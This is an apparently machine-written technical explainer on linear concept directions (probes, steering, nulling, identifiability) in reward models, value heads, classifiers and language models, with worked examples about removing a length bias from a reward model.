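# Linear concept directions in reward models and other networks without a next-token softmax

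## Concept directions, output heads and the checks to make

The hidden state h of a neural network is the vector of activations it computes for an input at a given layer. In a large language model, h has thousands of coordinates. Researchers have found that many concepts a person would recognise, such as the language of a text or the sentiment of a film review, vary along particular directions in the space of hidden states. The linear representation hypothesis is the conjecture that networks store concepts this way in general. Several tools that need little compute rely on this hypothesis: linear classifiers that read a concept from h, vectors that change the output when added to h, and projections that delete a concept from h.

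Most of the theory behind the hypothesis concerns language models that end in a softmax output head. This head gives every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a score linear in h and turns the scores into probabilities. Many networks have other kinds of output. A reward model outputs one score for an answer, a value head predicts future reward, a safety classifier outputs a probability of harm, and a diffusion model estimates the noise in a corrupted image. The same probing and steering code runs on all of them, but the results may not mean the same thing.

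A team might want to find the representation of length inside a reward model and remove it, because the model scores long answers too high and its scores will be used to train a chatbot. Some recent reward models have the opposite bias and score long answers too low. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tried this in *One Bias After Another*, using grade-school maths questions. They had a language model write a concise correct answer to each question and then pad it, from an average of about 171 words to about 477, so that the two answers differed in verbosity but not in correctness. They averaged the hidden states of the padded answers, subtracted the average for the concise ones, and removed the resulting direction from every hidden state before scoring.

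We need further evidence before calling that vector "length", because we can compute a difference of averages for any two sets of texts.

### The vectors and how to get them

In a transformer, the architecture behind most large language models, the hidden state h at each token position is a running total called the residual stream. Each layer computes an update from h and adds it to h. Nadaf (2026) uses this sum in *reward-lens*, a software library for inspecting reward models, to split a score into parts. The final h is the token's starting vector plus one contribution from every attention sublayer and every feed-forward sublayer, so in a 32-layer model it is the sum of 65 vectors, each of which contributes a share of the score.

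Four operations on h come up again and again:

- A linear probe outputs σ(q·h + q₀), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into a probability, and fitting to labelled examples sets q and q₀. Example: the probability, from an answer's hidden state, that the answer exceeds 300 words.
- A difference-of-means direction is the average h over examples that have the concept minus the average over examples that lack it, usually rescaled to unit length. Example: padded answers minus concise ones.
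- Steering replaces h with h + αv, for a vector v and a strength α. Example: add the length vector to the hidden state of a short answer and see whether the score moves as it does for long answers.
- Nulling replaces h with h − (p·h)p, for a unit vector p. Example: with p as the length vector, padded and concise answers end up with the same component along p, namely zero.

### Three claims under one name

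Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, distinguished three senses of "linear representation". In the measurement sense, a linear probe can read the concept. For example, the log-odds that the output is French are a linear function of the hidden state h. In the intervention sense, adding a vector changes the concept and leaves others alone, so an English-to-French vector changes the language of the output but not whether it concerns a man or a woman. In the subspace sense, the concept lies along a direction, so "queen" minus "king" points the same way as "woman" minus "man". Much later work extends the subspace sense by treating a whole hidden state as a sum of concept vectors, each scaled by how strongly its concept is present.

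For length, these claims support different uses. A probe that detects length is enough to monitor it. Changing the score on purpose requires an intervention that works. Removing length without damaging everything else requires that length was added as a separate term, or nearly so, because otherwise subtracting it doesn't make sense.

Park and colleagues proved that the senses of a concept direction line up in the final layer of a softmax language model, given a suitable inner product (a rule for measuring angles and lengths). *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) explains that they differ without such a rule because steering vectors and probe vectors respond differently to a change of coordinates. If we rewrite the hidden states as h′ = Ah and adjust the rest of the network so that its outputs stay the same, a steering vector v becomes Av, but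 a probe vector q must become A⁻ᵀq (the inverse transpose of A times q) to give the same readings. If A stretches one coordinate tenfold, the steering vector's entry there grows tenfold and the probe's entry shrinks tenfold. The two vectors have the same number of entries, and people routinely take the cosine between them or add probe weights to h as if they were a steering vector. Both practices assume an inner product, which the network's outputs alone may not determine.

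Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, gave the same split a quantitative form. They call a set of features linearly represented if h = z₁a₁ + … + zₘaₘ, where zᵢ is the strength of feature i and aᵢ its representation vector. They call feature i linearly accessible if some probe vector qᵢ satisfies qᵢ·h ≈ zᵢ. Substituting the sum into the probe gives

qᵢ·h = z₁(qᵢ·a₁) + … + zₘ(qᵢ·aₘ),

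so a clean reading needs qᵢ·aᵢ near 1 and little total interference from the other features. Nothing here requires qᵢ to point along aᵢ, and Garg and colleagues construct cases where the two are almost at right angles. (If all the vectors have length close to 1 and the readings are accurate, the two must nearly coincide.) Accessibility also costs more room. Suppose at most k of the m features are active at once. A nonlinear decoder can recover them from a number of dimensions proportional to k log(m/k), whereas linear probes need a number that grows almost as k². A layer can therefore hold a perfectly linear sum that no set of linear probes reads accurately.

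A two-dimensional example shows what this does to the team's plan. Let length have representation vector (1, 0) and correctness (1, 1). An answer with length L and correctness C then has h = (L + C, C). The probe vector (1, −1) reads length exactly, since (L + C) − C = L. Let the reward be the first coordinate of h, which is L + C, so that length counts as much as correctness. Now try to remove length:

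- Nulling along the representation vector (1, 0) leaves h = (0, C) and a reward of zero for every answer. The bias has gone, and so has all sensitivity to correctness.
- Nulling along the probe vector leaves a reward of C + L/2. Half the bias survives, even though the probe now reads zero on every answer.
- Reading L with the probe vector and subtracting L times the representation vector leaves h = (C, C) and a reward of C, as wanted.

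Averages over well-matched pairs estimate the representation vector, while a fitted probe estimates something closer to the probe vector. The clean removal uses both vectors. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the vectors for length and correctness may overlap far less than they do here, and nulling one along a difference of means may then do little damage to the other. That damage needs to be measured in each model.

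A successful probe also doesn't establish that h is a plain sum of concepts. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, trained small recurrent networks to copy or reverse strings of numbers. If the hidden state were a sum of one vector per number, the strings 2, 1, 7 and 2, 7, 1 would give the same h and the task would be impossible. The networks solved it perfectly, and linear probes could still mostly recover which number was in which position. Zhang and McCoy fit the hidden states with a sum over pairs of a number and its position, which is also linear but richer than a plain sum of concepts because it encodes position.

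### Output heads and where they sit

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to turn a language model into a chatbot, involves several heads. The chatbot itself keeps the next-token softmax. Each token y has a weight vector u_y, and the probability of y after the text x is

P(y | x) = exp(u_y·h) / Σ exp(u_y′·h),

with the sum running over the whole vocabulary. The log-odds between two tokens are (u_y − u_y′)·h, a linear function of h, and the proofs about softmax models start from there.

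To build a reward model, engineers usually take a language model, put aside its token weights and attach a single weight vector w, the reward direction. The score of answer y to prompt x is r(x, y) = w·h + b, with h taken from the last token of the answer. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual training. People compare two answers to one prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model turns scores into a probability of choice:

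P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)).

If one answer scores 2 points higher than another, the predicted probability that it is preferred is about 88%. Training minimises −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)), commonly in one pass over the data to avoid overfitting. With a linear head, the score difference is w·(h_chosen − h_rejected). The offset b cancels, as does any amount added to the scores of all answers to the same prompt, so comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of the reward.

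The chatbot, now called the policy, then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning raises the expected score minus β times a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Ideally, the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability times exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward. The size of the rewards matters as well as their ranking, because doubling r has the same effect as halving β. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Reward Bias Substitution* that two reward models can rank every pair of answers identically and still produce different chatbots. For the team removing length, unchanged ranking accuracy after the edit therefore does not guarantee that the edit did no harm.

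| Head | Output | Training target | Place in the pipeline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Next-token softmax | P(y) proportional to exp(u_y·h) | The next token | The chatbot; also judges that write their verdicts as text |
| Scalar reward head | r = w·h + b, once per answer | Human choices between two answers | Scores answers during reinforcement learning, or picks the best of several |
| Value head | V = w·h + b, at every token | The reward still to come under the current chatbot | Baseline for deciding which tokens did better than expected |
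| Sigmoid or class head | σ(w·h + b), or a softmax over a few classes | Labels such as correct or incorrect | Answer checkers, step-by-step checkers, safety filters |
| Denoiser | A vector the size of the noisy input | The noise that training added | The image generator itself, in the chatbot's place |

The value head estimates V(sₜ) = E[rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + … | sₜ], where sₜ is the text so far and γ, often 1, discounts later rewards. It has the same shape as a reward head, but its training targets change whenever the chatbot does. Class heads include those of outcome reward models, which output at each token the probability that the final answer will be correct, and process reward models, which classify each reasoning step as correct, neutral or incorrect. The denoiser's output estimates, up to a known factor, the score function ∇ log p(x), the direction in which a noisy image x becomes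 more probable, so a concept has no short list of options or single number to push up or down.

### The order of the checks

We can start with what the head determines, because working this out takes algebra and no data. A scalar head takes one linear reading of h, using its weight vector w, whereas a softmax over a large vocabulary takes tens of thousands. Any change to the final h orthogonal to w leaves the reward unchanged, so the scores give no information about how concepts are arranged in those directions.

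Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* that networks are forced to represent concepts linearly because they read them through linear maps. They trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97 with a small nonlinear network as its head. The head reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same hidden states reached about 20%. With some random seeds the network arranged its numbers in a circle anyway, and in those runs the probe worked. So a nonlinear head allows linear structure without requiring it. This is only one toy task, and the accompanying theorem assumes that a linear map can already recover the feature, which is much of what a sceptic would dispute. The paper does suggest one reason for optimism about finding linear concept directions in reward models, because their attention layers still pass information through linear maps whatever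 the output head.

A reward model is usually initialized from a language model, so it may have a direction for length that it learned in next-token training and that preference training left unchanged. Training toward a score may instead have removed that direction, and the output head's formula is not enough to determine which happened.

Probes come next, and a probing result needs to be specific. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) propose that any claim name the model, layer, feature and dataset. Their best example is a network trained on moves in the board game Othello, where probes for "black stone or white stone" reached only 62–75% accuracy but probes for "my stone or the opponent's" reached 99%. "Length" is also ambiguous. It can mean a count of tokens, padding at fixed content or the number of reasoning steps, and one of these features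 may be linear where another is not. The layer matters too, because the softmax proofs cover only the final layer, whereas experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle ones. Lee and colleagues list this mismatch as an open problem.

A probe shows that information about length is present in h, but testing whether the rest of the network uses it takes an intervention. Measurements made with and without an intervention can differ greatly. Nadaf compared how much each component of two reward models contributes to the score along w with how much the score changes when a patch swaps that component's activity between the preferred and the rejected answer. Over roughly 695 answer pairs per model, the rank correlations were −0.26 and −0.03, so components with larger contributions had, if anything, slightly smaller effects when patched.

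An intervention that corrects the reward score as intended can still cause problems in a chatbot trained on that score. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter chatbot against a reward model with a length penalty. Its answers got shorter, but they also became more confident in wording and less accurate on open-ended trivia, while multiple-choice accuracy held steady. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy did not change, so the penalty caused the shift. The researchers propose that pressure moved from one flawed cue to a correlated one. Their penalty was on token count and did not edit hidden states, but the same mechanism would apply to nulling. They recommend testing any such fix on the outputs of at least two chatbots optimised against the corrected reward, and reporting confidence, flattery and correctness alongside length.

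## What the softmax output guarantees in a language model

Some results about linear concept directions follow from the softmax formula by algebra alone, and others need assumptions about the text or the training. The difference matters for a reward model, which has no next-token softmax.

### The final hidden state as a natural parameter

Write h(x) for the final hidden state after the text x, meaning the vector that the token weights multiply. Taking the logarithm of the softmax gives

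log P(y | x) = u_y·h(x) − log Σ exp(u_y′·h(x)).

Distributions of this form are an exponential family. In any such family, the log-probability of an outcome is the dot product of a parameter vector and a statistic of the outcome, minus a normalising term, plus a term that depends only on the outcome. Here the statistic of token y is its weight vector u_y, and the parameter vector, called the natural parameter, is h(x). The term that depends only on the token is zero unless the head adds a fixed bias to each token's score. Several other output heads fit the same form with a different statistic.

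The normalising term cancels between two tokens, which leaves the linear log-odds of the previous section. For one pair of words,

log P("queen" | x) − log P("king" | x) = (u_queen − u_king)·h(x).

If the product on the right is 2, "queen" is e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable as "king". These log-odds are linear in h(x) by construction, even in an untrained network, and so are the log-odds of "queen" against "gravel". Linearity for one pair is therefore no evidence that the model has a concept of gender. Gender involves many pairs, so we need to check whether u_queen − u_king points the same way as u_woman − u_man.

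*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) shows that two token differences are parallel exactly when the log-odds of the two token pairs are proportional in every text, setting aside parts of the vectors that never affect the output. If u_queen − u_king is half of u_woman − u_man, then any text that makes "woman" e⁴ times as probable as "man" must make "queen" e² times as probable as "king". In real text this can hold only roughly. For example, a passage about castling in chess should make "king" far more probable than "queen", though it gives no evidence about whether "woman" or "man" is more probable.

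Because of the exponential form, adding a small vector δ to h changes the next-token distribution by a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, of about ½ δᵀCδ, where C is the covariance matrix of the token vectors, weighted by their current probabilities. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) extends this formula to earlier layers using the derivative of the layers in between. Over 99 small pushes in 11 models, the ratio of measured to predicted change had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224. Two steering vectors of equal length can therefore have very different effects, and for small steps the difference is predictable.

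### Same outputs, same hidden states up to a linear map

Suppose two language models share a vocabulary and a hidden width d, and give every token the same probability after every text. How different can their hidden states be? Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that under one further condition an invertible linear map takes one model's final hidden states to the other's. Mark the second model's quantities with a prime. The proof is short:

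1. Fix a reference token y₀. Both models give the same log-odds between y and y₀, and the normalising terms cancel, so (u_y − u_y₀)·h(x) = (u′_y − u′_y₀)·h′(x) for every text x.
2. Choose d tokens whose differences from y₀ are linearly independent in the first model. Stack those differences as the rows of a square matrix L, and the second model's differences for the same tokens as the rows of L′. The d equations become L h(x) = L′ h′(x).
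3. L has an inverse, so h(x) = A h′(x) with A = L⁻¹L′. The matrix A does not depend on x.
4. If the first model's hidden states span all d dimensions, A must reach all d dimensions too, so it is invertible.
5. Putting h = A h′ back into step 1 gives u′_y − u′_y₀ = Aᵀ(u_y − u_y₀) for every token.

The argument also requires the diversity condition, which supplies the independent differences in step 2 and the spanning hidden states in step 4. (Roeder and colleagues instead assumed that L′ is also invertible, which gives step 4 directly.) The diversity condition requires at least d + 1 tokens. The smallest GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, has enough, with about 50,000 tokens and a width of 768. A ten-class classifier with the same width fails the condition because it has at most nine independent differences.

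No stronger theorem can be proved from the outputs alone, because changing the final layer's coordinates with any invertible matrix A leaves the outputs unchanged. Any property of the final layer that depends on the choice of A is therefore specific to one set of weights, and the model's behaviour does not determine it.

As described earlier, a linear probe still works after a change of A if its weights change to match. Yao and colleagues list what else every such map preserves: points on a line stay on a line, and subspaces keep their dimension and their intersections. Angles can change, so directions for gender and plurality that are at right angles in one model can be at almost any angle in an equivalent one. A difference of means changes with the coordinates and so gives the same direction in either model, but principal components and probes fitted with the usual penalty on large weights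 do not.

Picozzi's comparison of ten separately trained models is consistent with this. For each model, Picozzi measured distances between texts using next-token distributions and then hidden states, and checked whether the models ranked the pairs of texts similarly. The mean rank correlation between models was 0.88 for output distances and 0.61 for distances between last-layer hidden states. This doesn't test the theorem, because the models' outputs were not identical, but raw distances between hidden states do seem less reproducible across models than output distances.

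### All or none

The diversity condition can fail even with a huge vocabulary. Suppose the hidden state has three coordinates but all token differences lie in the plane of the first two. The third coordinate then has no effect on the output probabilities, so one model could set it to zero and another could set it to the square of the first coordinate, and both would give the same probabilities. Four hidden states that form a parallelogram in the first model may not even lie in one plane in the second, and in that case no linear map takes the first model's states to the second's.

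Marconato and colleagues dropped the condition by restricting the result to part of the space. From the subspace spanned by the hidden states and the subspace spanned by the token differences, they construct two smaller subspaces that contain everything affecting the product of hidden states and token differences. If two models have the same outputs, an invertible linear map connects them on those smaller subspaces, but they can differ arbitrarily outside them. The models may even differ in width, which the earlier theorem did not allow, though they must share a vocabulary.

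Their main theorem concerns questions put to the model. Let s be a text and q a question appended to it, such as "Is the text written in English?". A model represents q linearly if, in the directions that matter for the reply, the hidden state after the question is a fixed linear map of the hidden state before it, plus a constant:

h(s followed by q) = A_q h(s) + a_q.

Multiplying both sides by u_yes − u_no gives a linear probe, because the log-odds of "yes" against "no" after the question become a linear function of h(s), the hidden state before the question. By the theorem, this property holds either in every model with a given next-token distribution or in none of them, provided that the directions involved lie inside the subspaces that affect the output. Under the same restriction, token differences that are parallel in one of these models are parallel in all of them.

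A linear probe for a concept can fail in every equivalent model. Suppose a model has a two-dimensional hidden state whose coordinates are the log-odds of two token pairs, and it correctly answers whether the two log-odds have opposite signs. The "yes" texts fill two opposite quadrants, so no straight line separates them from the "no" texts. The hidden states of every equivalent model are a linear transformation of these, so no linear probe succeeds there either.

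The theorem therefore shows that linearity carries over from one model to another, but it doesn't explain why linearity arises. Marconato and colleagues say this explicitly and leave the explanation to future work. They also point out that the theorem doesn't explain why researchers often see parallel structure when they plot the main principal components of hidden states or token vectors, since large distortions in the irrelevant directions could have hidden it. Either the models happen to meet the diversity condition, or something in the training keeps those distortions small.

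### Counterfactual word pairs

Park and colleagues, whose three senses of linear representation came up earlier, do aim to say when a concept has a direction. They define a binary concept by pairs of words that differ only in that concept: "king" and "queen", "man" and "woman". Suppose the token differences of all these pairs are positive multiples of one vector g. Two results follow from the softmax:

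- Given that the next token is "king" or "queen", the probability of "queen" is σ(c g·h), where c is that pair's multiple. So g works as a probe.
- Adding αv to h raises the log-odds of every pair if g·v > 0. It leaves a second concept alone if v is orthogonal to that concept's own vector g₂.

*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) restates the second result as a definition. A vector v represents a concept if adding any positive multiple of v makes the concept more probable without changing the probability of any causally separable concept, meaning one that can vary independently, as language and gender can. Such a v exists only if g is not a linear combination of the other concepts' corresponding vectors. So in a 4,096-dimensional space, at most 4,096 mutually separable concepts can each have such a v, which is restrictive if a model uses many more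 concepts.

The argument moves from parallel word pairs to probes and steering vectors. It assumes that the parallel pairs exist, which has to be tested by experiment. According to Lee and colleagues' summary, Park's group found shared directions in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, Meta's open language model from 2023, for gender, translation, plurality and country–capital pairs, among others, but not for part–whole pairs.

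Park and colleagues also reported that separable concepts were orthogonal under their chosen inner product. Later work cited by Lee and colleagues weakens this evidence. It found that random directions in high-dimensional spaces were nearly orthogonal, and that rescaling the space to equalise its variances could make random vectors nearly orthogonal without any causal separability.

Many concepts have no word pairs. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) gives truthfulness as an example and adds that a single pair may fit several concepts. Answer length is also hard to capture with word pairs. The log-odds of the end-of-answer token show whether the answer is about to stop, but no two next tokens differ in whether the text so far is padded. The word-pair argument would therefore not help the team trying to remove length,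 even if their network still had its softmax.

### A model of where the directions come from

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, tried to derive the parallel differences from a simplified account of language. In this account, m hidden yes-or-no concepts underlie the text, and each token corresponds to exactly one setting of all m concepts. A text settles some of the concepts and leaves the rest open, and the probabilities of the next token depend only on the settled ones. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles royalty but leaves gender open, so the next token may be "king" or "queen".

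The first result uses log-odds for a concept such as gender, in texts that leave the concept open. It assumes that the log-odds between a token and its opposite-gender counterpart equal the same constant for all such pairs and in all of these texts. Two token differences, "queen" minus "king" and "woman" minus "man", then have the same inner product with every hidden state from these texts. The difference between these two vectors is therefore orthogonal to all of those states, so the vectors have the same projection onto the space the states span.

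The assumption holds if the concepts are statistically independent, which is a strong requirement for natural language. The projection also loses a lot of information. It can discard directions that distinguish texts about women from texts about men, because the span includes only texts that leave gender unspecified.

Gradient descent fills that gap in their second result. If a text settles that the person is a woman, "king" should have probability zero. A softmax reaches zero only as the log-odds go to infinity, so the vectors keep growing throughout training. Jiang and colleagues isolate a subproblem with just two texts, one that settles the concept as present (hidden state h₁) and one that settles it as absent (h₀), and nothing else. For each token pair with difference vector Δ, the loss is

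exp(−Δ·h₁) + exp(Δ·h₀).

With h₁ and h₀ fixed, the token difference for every pair is trained to separate the same two points. Earlier work showed that gradient descent on such a loss converges in direction to the separator with the widest margin. That direction depends on h₁ and h₀ but not on the pair, so all the token differences end up parallel. If the hidden states are also trained, and all the vectors start orthogonal and equal in length, h₁ − h₀ aligns with the token differences too. Random vectors in a high-dimensional space approximately meet this starting condition.

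This statement covers only a small part of the problem. The hidden states are entries in a lookup table, not computed by a transformer, and the statement covers one concept at a time. In real text, a word's probability is also rarely exactly zero.

The simulations found linear structure in cases the proofs don't cover. Jiang and colleagues generated random networks of three to seven dependent concepts and trained vectors with as many dimensions as concepts. The average cosine between token differences for the same concept ranged from 0.972 to 0.997, and between token differences and hidden-state differences from 0.973 to 0.990. The log-odds condition can't explain this alignment, because the networks and their probabilities were random, so the researchers looked at gradient descent. Linear structure also appeared with the Adam optimiser, with some texts missing from training and, to a reasonable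 degree, with fewer dimensions than concepts.

The evidence from the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 is weaker. Jiang and colleagues took passages from books in two languages, averaged the difference in final hidden state between translations, and compared it with the token directions for 27 concepts from Park's group. The French–Spanish difference matched related token directions better than unrelated ones, and the other language pairs showed a similar pattern. The cosines were well below those in the simulations. Jiang and colleagues attribute the lower values to the complexity of natural language, and suggest that abstract concepts may need more than one dimension.

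Changing A can alter the cosine between a hidden-state difference and a token difference without changing any output. So if the match between them is real, the form of the softmax can't explain it, and some feature of training must. The gradient-descent argument is therefore needed to explain the match, because the identifiability theorem can't. A network trained with another loss needs its own version of that argument.

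### Models that are only close

The identifiability theorem requires two models to have exactly the same next-token distribution, and no two separately trained models do. Its conclusion need not hold even approximately when the distributions are only close in KL divergence, the usual measure of closeness. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) constructed pairs of models whose KL divergence goes to zero while their hidden states stay far from any linear relation.

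Two language models can have nearly identical output distributions even when their internal vectors are not close to linearly related. Suppose the first model's token vectors point outward from the origin in different directions, and each hidden state lies near the vector of its most probable token. The second model rearranges which token has which direction and moves each group of hidden states along with its token vector. Every text keeps the same most probable token, but the neighbouring vectors change, so the next most probable tokens are different. If all the token vectors are made longer, the most probable token takes nearly all the probability, and the differences among the other tokens have almost no effect on the KL divergence. In one simulation, lengthening the token vectors from 3 to 18 cut the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when one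 set of vectors is a linear image of the other, stayed at or below 0.001 throughout.

A similar result appeared in trained image classifiers. Two networks with two-dimensional hidden states had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but one placed trucks between cars and ships and the other placed them between cars and horses. The two networks' canonical correlation was 0.55. Although they performed about equally well, their output distributions were not close, with a KL divergence of about 1.1. On a synthetic task, wider networks were closer to each other in both outputs and hidden states, which gives some reason to expect the same of large models.

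A better measure of closeness compares the scores before the softmax. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, centre each model's scores to average zero and take the root-mean-square difference D between the two models. They proved that

mean canonical correlation ≥ 1 − D²/(dμ),

where μ is the d-th largest eigenvalue of the covariance of the scores. If D is small, a concept that a probe can read in one model is also nearly readable in the other. The guarantee is weak when μ is tiny, which happens if some direction of h barely moves the scores.

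KL divergence bounds D only if every token has at least some minimum probability τ, in which case D² ≤ (4 log²τ / τ) × KL. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ is at most 1/50,000, so the factor multiplying KL is at least 23 million. Even if the KL divergence were one millionth, the bound would allow D² to be about 23.

The practical case is distillation, in which a student model learns to copy a teacher's outputs. In one experiment, students trained on bird images with 33 classes, and the teacher's hidden states also encoded attributes such as crest colour. Students trained to minimise KL divergence did well on the classes, but a linear probe for the 33 attribute values scored only slightly above chance. Students trained to match the teacher's scores came within 17 percentage points of the teacher's attribute accuracy. However, the score-matching students also ended up with lower KL divergence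 than the students trained to minimise it, so some of the gap may come from poor optimisation. Even so, anyone who wants to use a large model's concept direction in a distilled copy should test it again there.

### Curved features and earlier layers

A model with a softmax head can have features that no single direction captures. Suppose the token vectors for the seven days of the week are spaced evenly around a circle in some plane of the hidden space. The log-odds between any two days are still linear in h, as the softmax requires, but no direction captures the days' cyclic order, in which Sunday is next to Monday. Lee and colleagues list published examples of circles for days and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and of spirals for numbers. Equivalent models share such a feature too, because an invertible linear map turns a circle into an ellipse that still lies in a plane. A team that looks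 for one direction in such a case will find a vector that captures only part of the feature.

The proofs cover only the last layer because the computation after any earlier hidden state includes nonlinear steps. In principle, later layers can undo any invertible change to that state, linear or nonlinear, without altering the output. Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences and found the last layers much more linearly related across models than three earlier layers. The evidence for a length probe in a middle layer of a language model is therefore only experimental, as it would be in a reward model.

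## Counting the directions that an output head determines

The identifiability proof for language models works because equal softmax probabilities imply equal log-odds, and log-odds are linear in h. Several other output heads have a similar property, so we can repeat the proof for each of them and count how many directions of h its outputs determine. The output of a reward model with a single score determines one direction.

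### The same argument for other heads

Suppose the head multiplies h by a matrix W, with one row per output, and the result η = Wh is the parameter of a probability distribution over labels. Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues (2023), in *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity*, proved linear identifiability for heads of this form. They require that two different values of η never give the same distribution, which we can check for the common cases:

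- Bernoulli, for yes-or-no labels. The probability of "yes" is σ(η), and σ is strictly increasing, so the probability determines η.
- Gaussian with fixed variance, for numerical labels. The label is η plus noise, and maximum likelihood amounts to minimising squared error. The mean of the distribution is η.
- Categorical, for a choice among C options. Adding one number to every entry of η leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so they determine only the differences between entries.

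The categorical head therefore fails the requirement as it stands. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, fix this by subtracting the average row of W from every row. This leaves the probabilities unchanged, and the rank of the centred matrix (its number of linearly independent rows) equals the number of linearly independent differences between the original rows. From here on, W means this centred matrix when the head is a softmax.

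If two models give the same output on every input, then W h(x) = W′ h′(x) for every x, where primes mark the second model. If W has rank d, the width of h, we can solve for h(x) as a linear function of h′(x), as in the language-model proof. If the rank is lower, the equation determines only the component of h in the span of W's rows, up to a linear map. The component orthogonal to every row is unconstrained, like the irrelevant directions in a language model that fails the diversity condition.

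Zhou and Klindt also compare a trained network with the true variables behind its data. Let z be the vector of those variables, and assume that each input determines z and that the log-odds of the labels are linear in z, with a centred coefficient matrix W*. If the network is at least as wide as the rank of W*, every encoder that minimises the expected loss has the form

h = Az + ν(z),

where A is a constant matrix and ν(z) has no effect on the output. The loss leaves ν otherwise unconstrained.

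This guarantee doesn't hold for a narrower network. In simulations where W* had rank 8, nonlinear encoders fitted the labels better than linear ones at widths 2, 4 and 6, and both kinds fitted almost perfectly at widths 8 and 10. A language model could be too narrow, because the true log-odds of 50,000 tokens may need more than a few thousand dimensions. Under the diversity condition, two language models with identical outputs would still have hidden states that are linearly related to each other, but those states need not be linear in the variables that generated the text.

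### Rank as the dividing line

Consider a safety classifier that ends in a softmax over two classes, "safe" and "harmful". Its probability of harm is

exp(u₁·h) / (exp(u₀·h) + exp(u₁·h)) = σ((u₁ − u₀)·h),

which is a sigmoid head with weight vector u₁ − u₀. This softmax determines one direction, just as a scalar head does. Extra options don't help if their vectors lie on one line: a softmax over "poor", "fair" and "good" with vectors 0, u and 2u still depends on h only through u·h. A regression network with d linearly independent outputs, on the other hand, determines all d dimensions without any softmax. So the rank of W is a better guide than whether the head is a softmax.

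Marconato and colleagues define the effective complexity of a language model as the dimension of the part of h that affects the output. They show that all models with the same next-token distribution have the same effective complexity.

The table gives upper limits for a hidden state of width d. No head can exceed d, however many outputs it has.

| Output head | Most directions the outputs can determine | Reason |
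| --- | --- | --- |
| Next-token softmax | d | The vocabulary supplies far more than d differences |
| Softmax over C classes | C − 1 | Only differences between classes count |
| K sigmoid labels | K | One weight vector per label |
| 19 reward objectives | 19 | One weight vector per objective |
| One reward | 1 | A single weight vector |

The 19 objectives are the separate qualities on which the reward model ArmoRM rates an answer. In a model of width 4,096, these 19 outputs would leave at least 4,077 dimensions free, and a single reward would leave 4,095.

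A head can determine the maximum number of directions in theory but far fewer in practice. Suppose quality q and formality f each take the values +1 and −1, and two rewards equal q and q + 0.01f. The weight vectors are linearly independent, so the rewards determine f, which is 100 times their difference. But an error of 0.01 in either reward shifts this estimate by 1, which is as large as f itself. Nineteen ratings that mostly rise and fall together could have the same problem. So we should look at the singular values of W (how strongly it stretches each of its independent directions) as well as its rank.

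Results about models that are only close to each other don't simply carry over to small heads either. Nielsen and colleagues assume more labels than hidden dimensions, but a reward model has far fewer outputs than hidden dimensions.

### What preferences determine

A reward model trained on comparisons has an additional ambiguity, because people's choices depend on reward differences. Suppose two reward models give the same Bradley–Terry probability for every pair of answers to a prompt x. Since σ is strictly increasing, the reward differences agree:

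r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = r′(x, y₁) − r′(x, y₂).

Rearranging gives r(x, y₁) − r′(x, y₁) = r(x, y₂) − r′(x, y₂). The gap between the two models is therefore the same for every answer to x, and we can call it c(x). The converse, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves, is the cancellation described earlier. With linear heads,

w·h(x, y) = w′·h′(x, y) + c(x).

So the preferences determine only one linear function of h, up to an additive constant for each prompt, and do not constrain h in any direction orthogonal to w.

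The shift does not affect ideal reinforcement learning, because it multiplies exp(r/β) by the same factor for every answer to the prompt, and the factor cancels. But it can mislead a team that studies hidden states. If the team compares padded answers to maths questions with concise answers to travel questions, two reward models with identical preferences could differ in which set they score higher on average, because c(x) may differ between maths and travel questions.

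If both sets answer the same questions, as in the experiment by Fein and colleagues, c(x) cancels from the difference of means, v. The preferences determine w·v, the average change in score from padding. They don't determine anything else about v, such as whether other padded answers lie in the same direction.

This algebra takes the model's preference for every pair as given, but training data cover few pairs. The classical Bradley–Terry setting has a fixed list of items, such as chess players, each with its own strength. According to the identifiability appendix of *ResponseRank* (2025), the data determine those strengths up to one constant if the comparison graph is strongly connected, meaning that a chain of wins leads from any item to any other. Preference data for chatbots often contain two answers and one verdict per prompt. The losing answer has no wins, so no chain leads from it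 to the winner. If each answer had its own free score, the best fit would put the winner infinitely far ahead.

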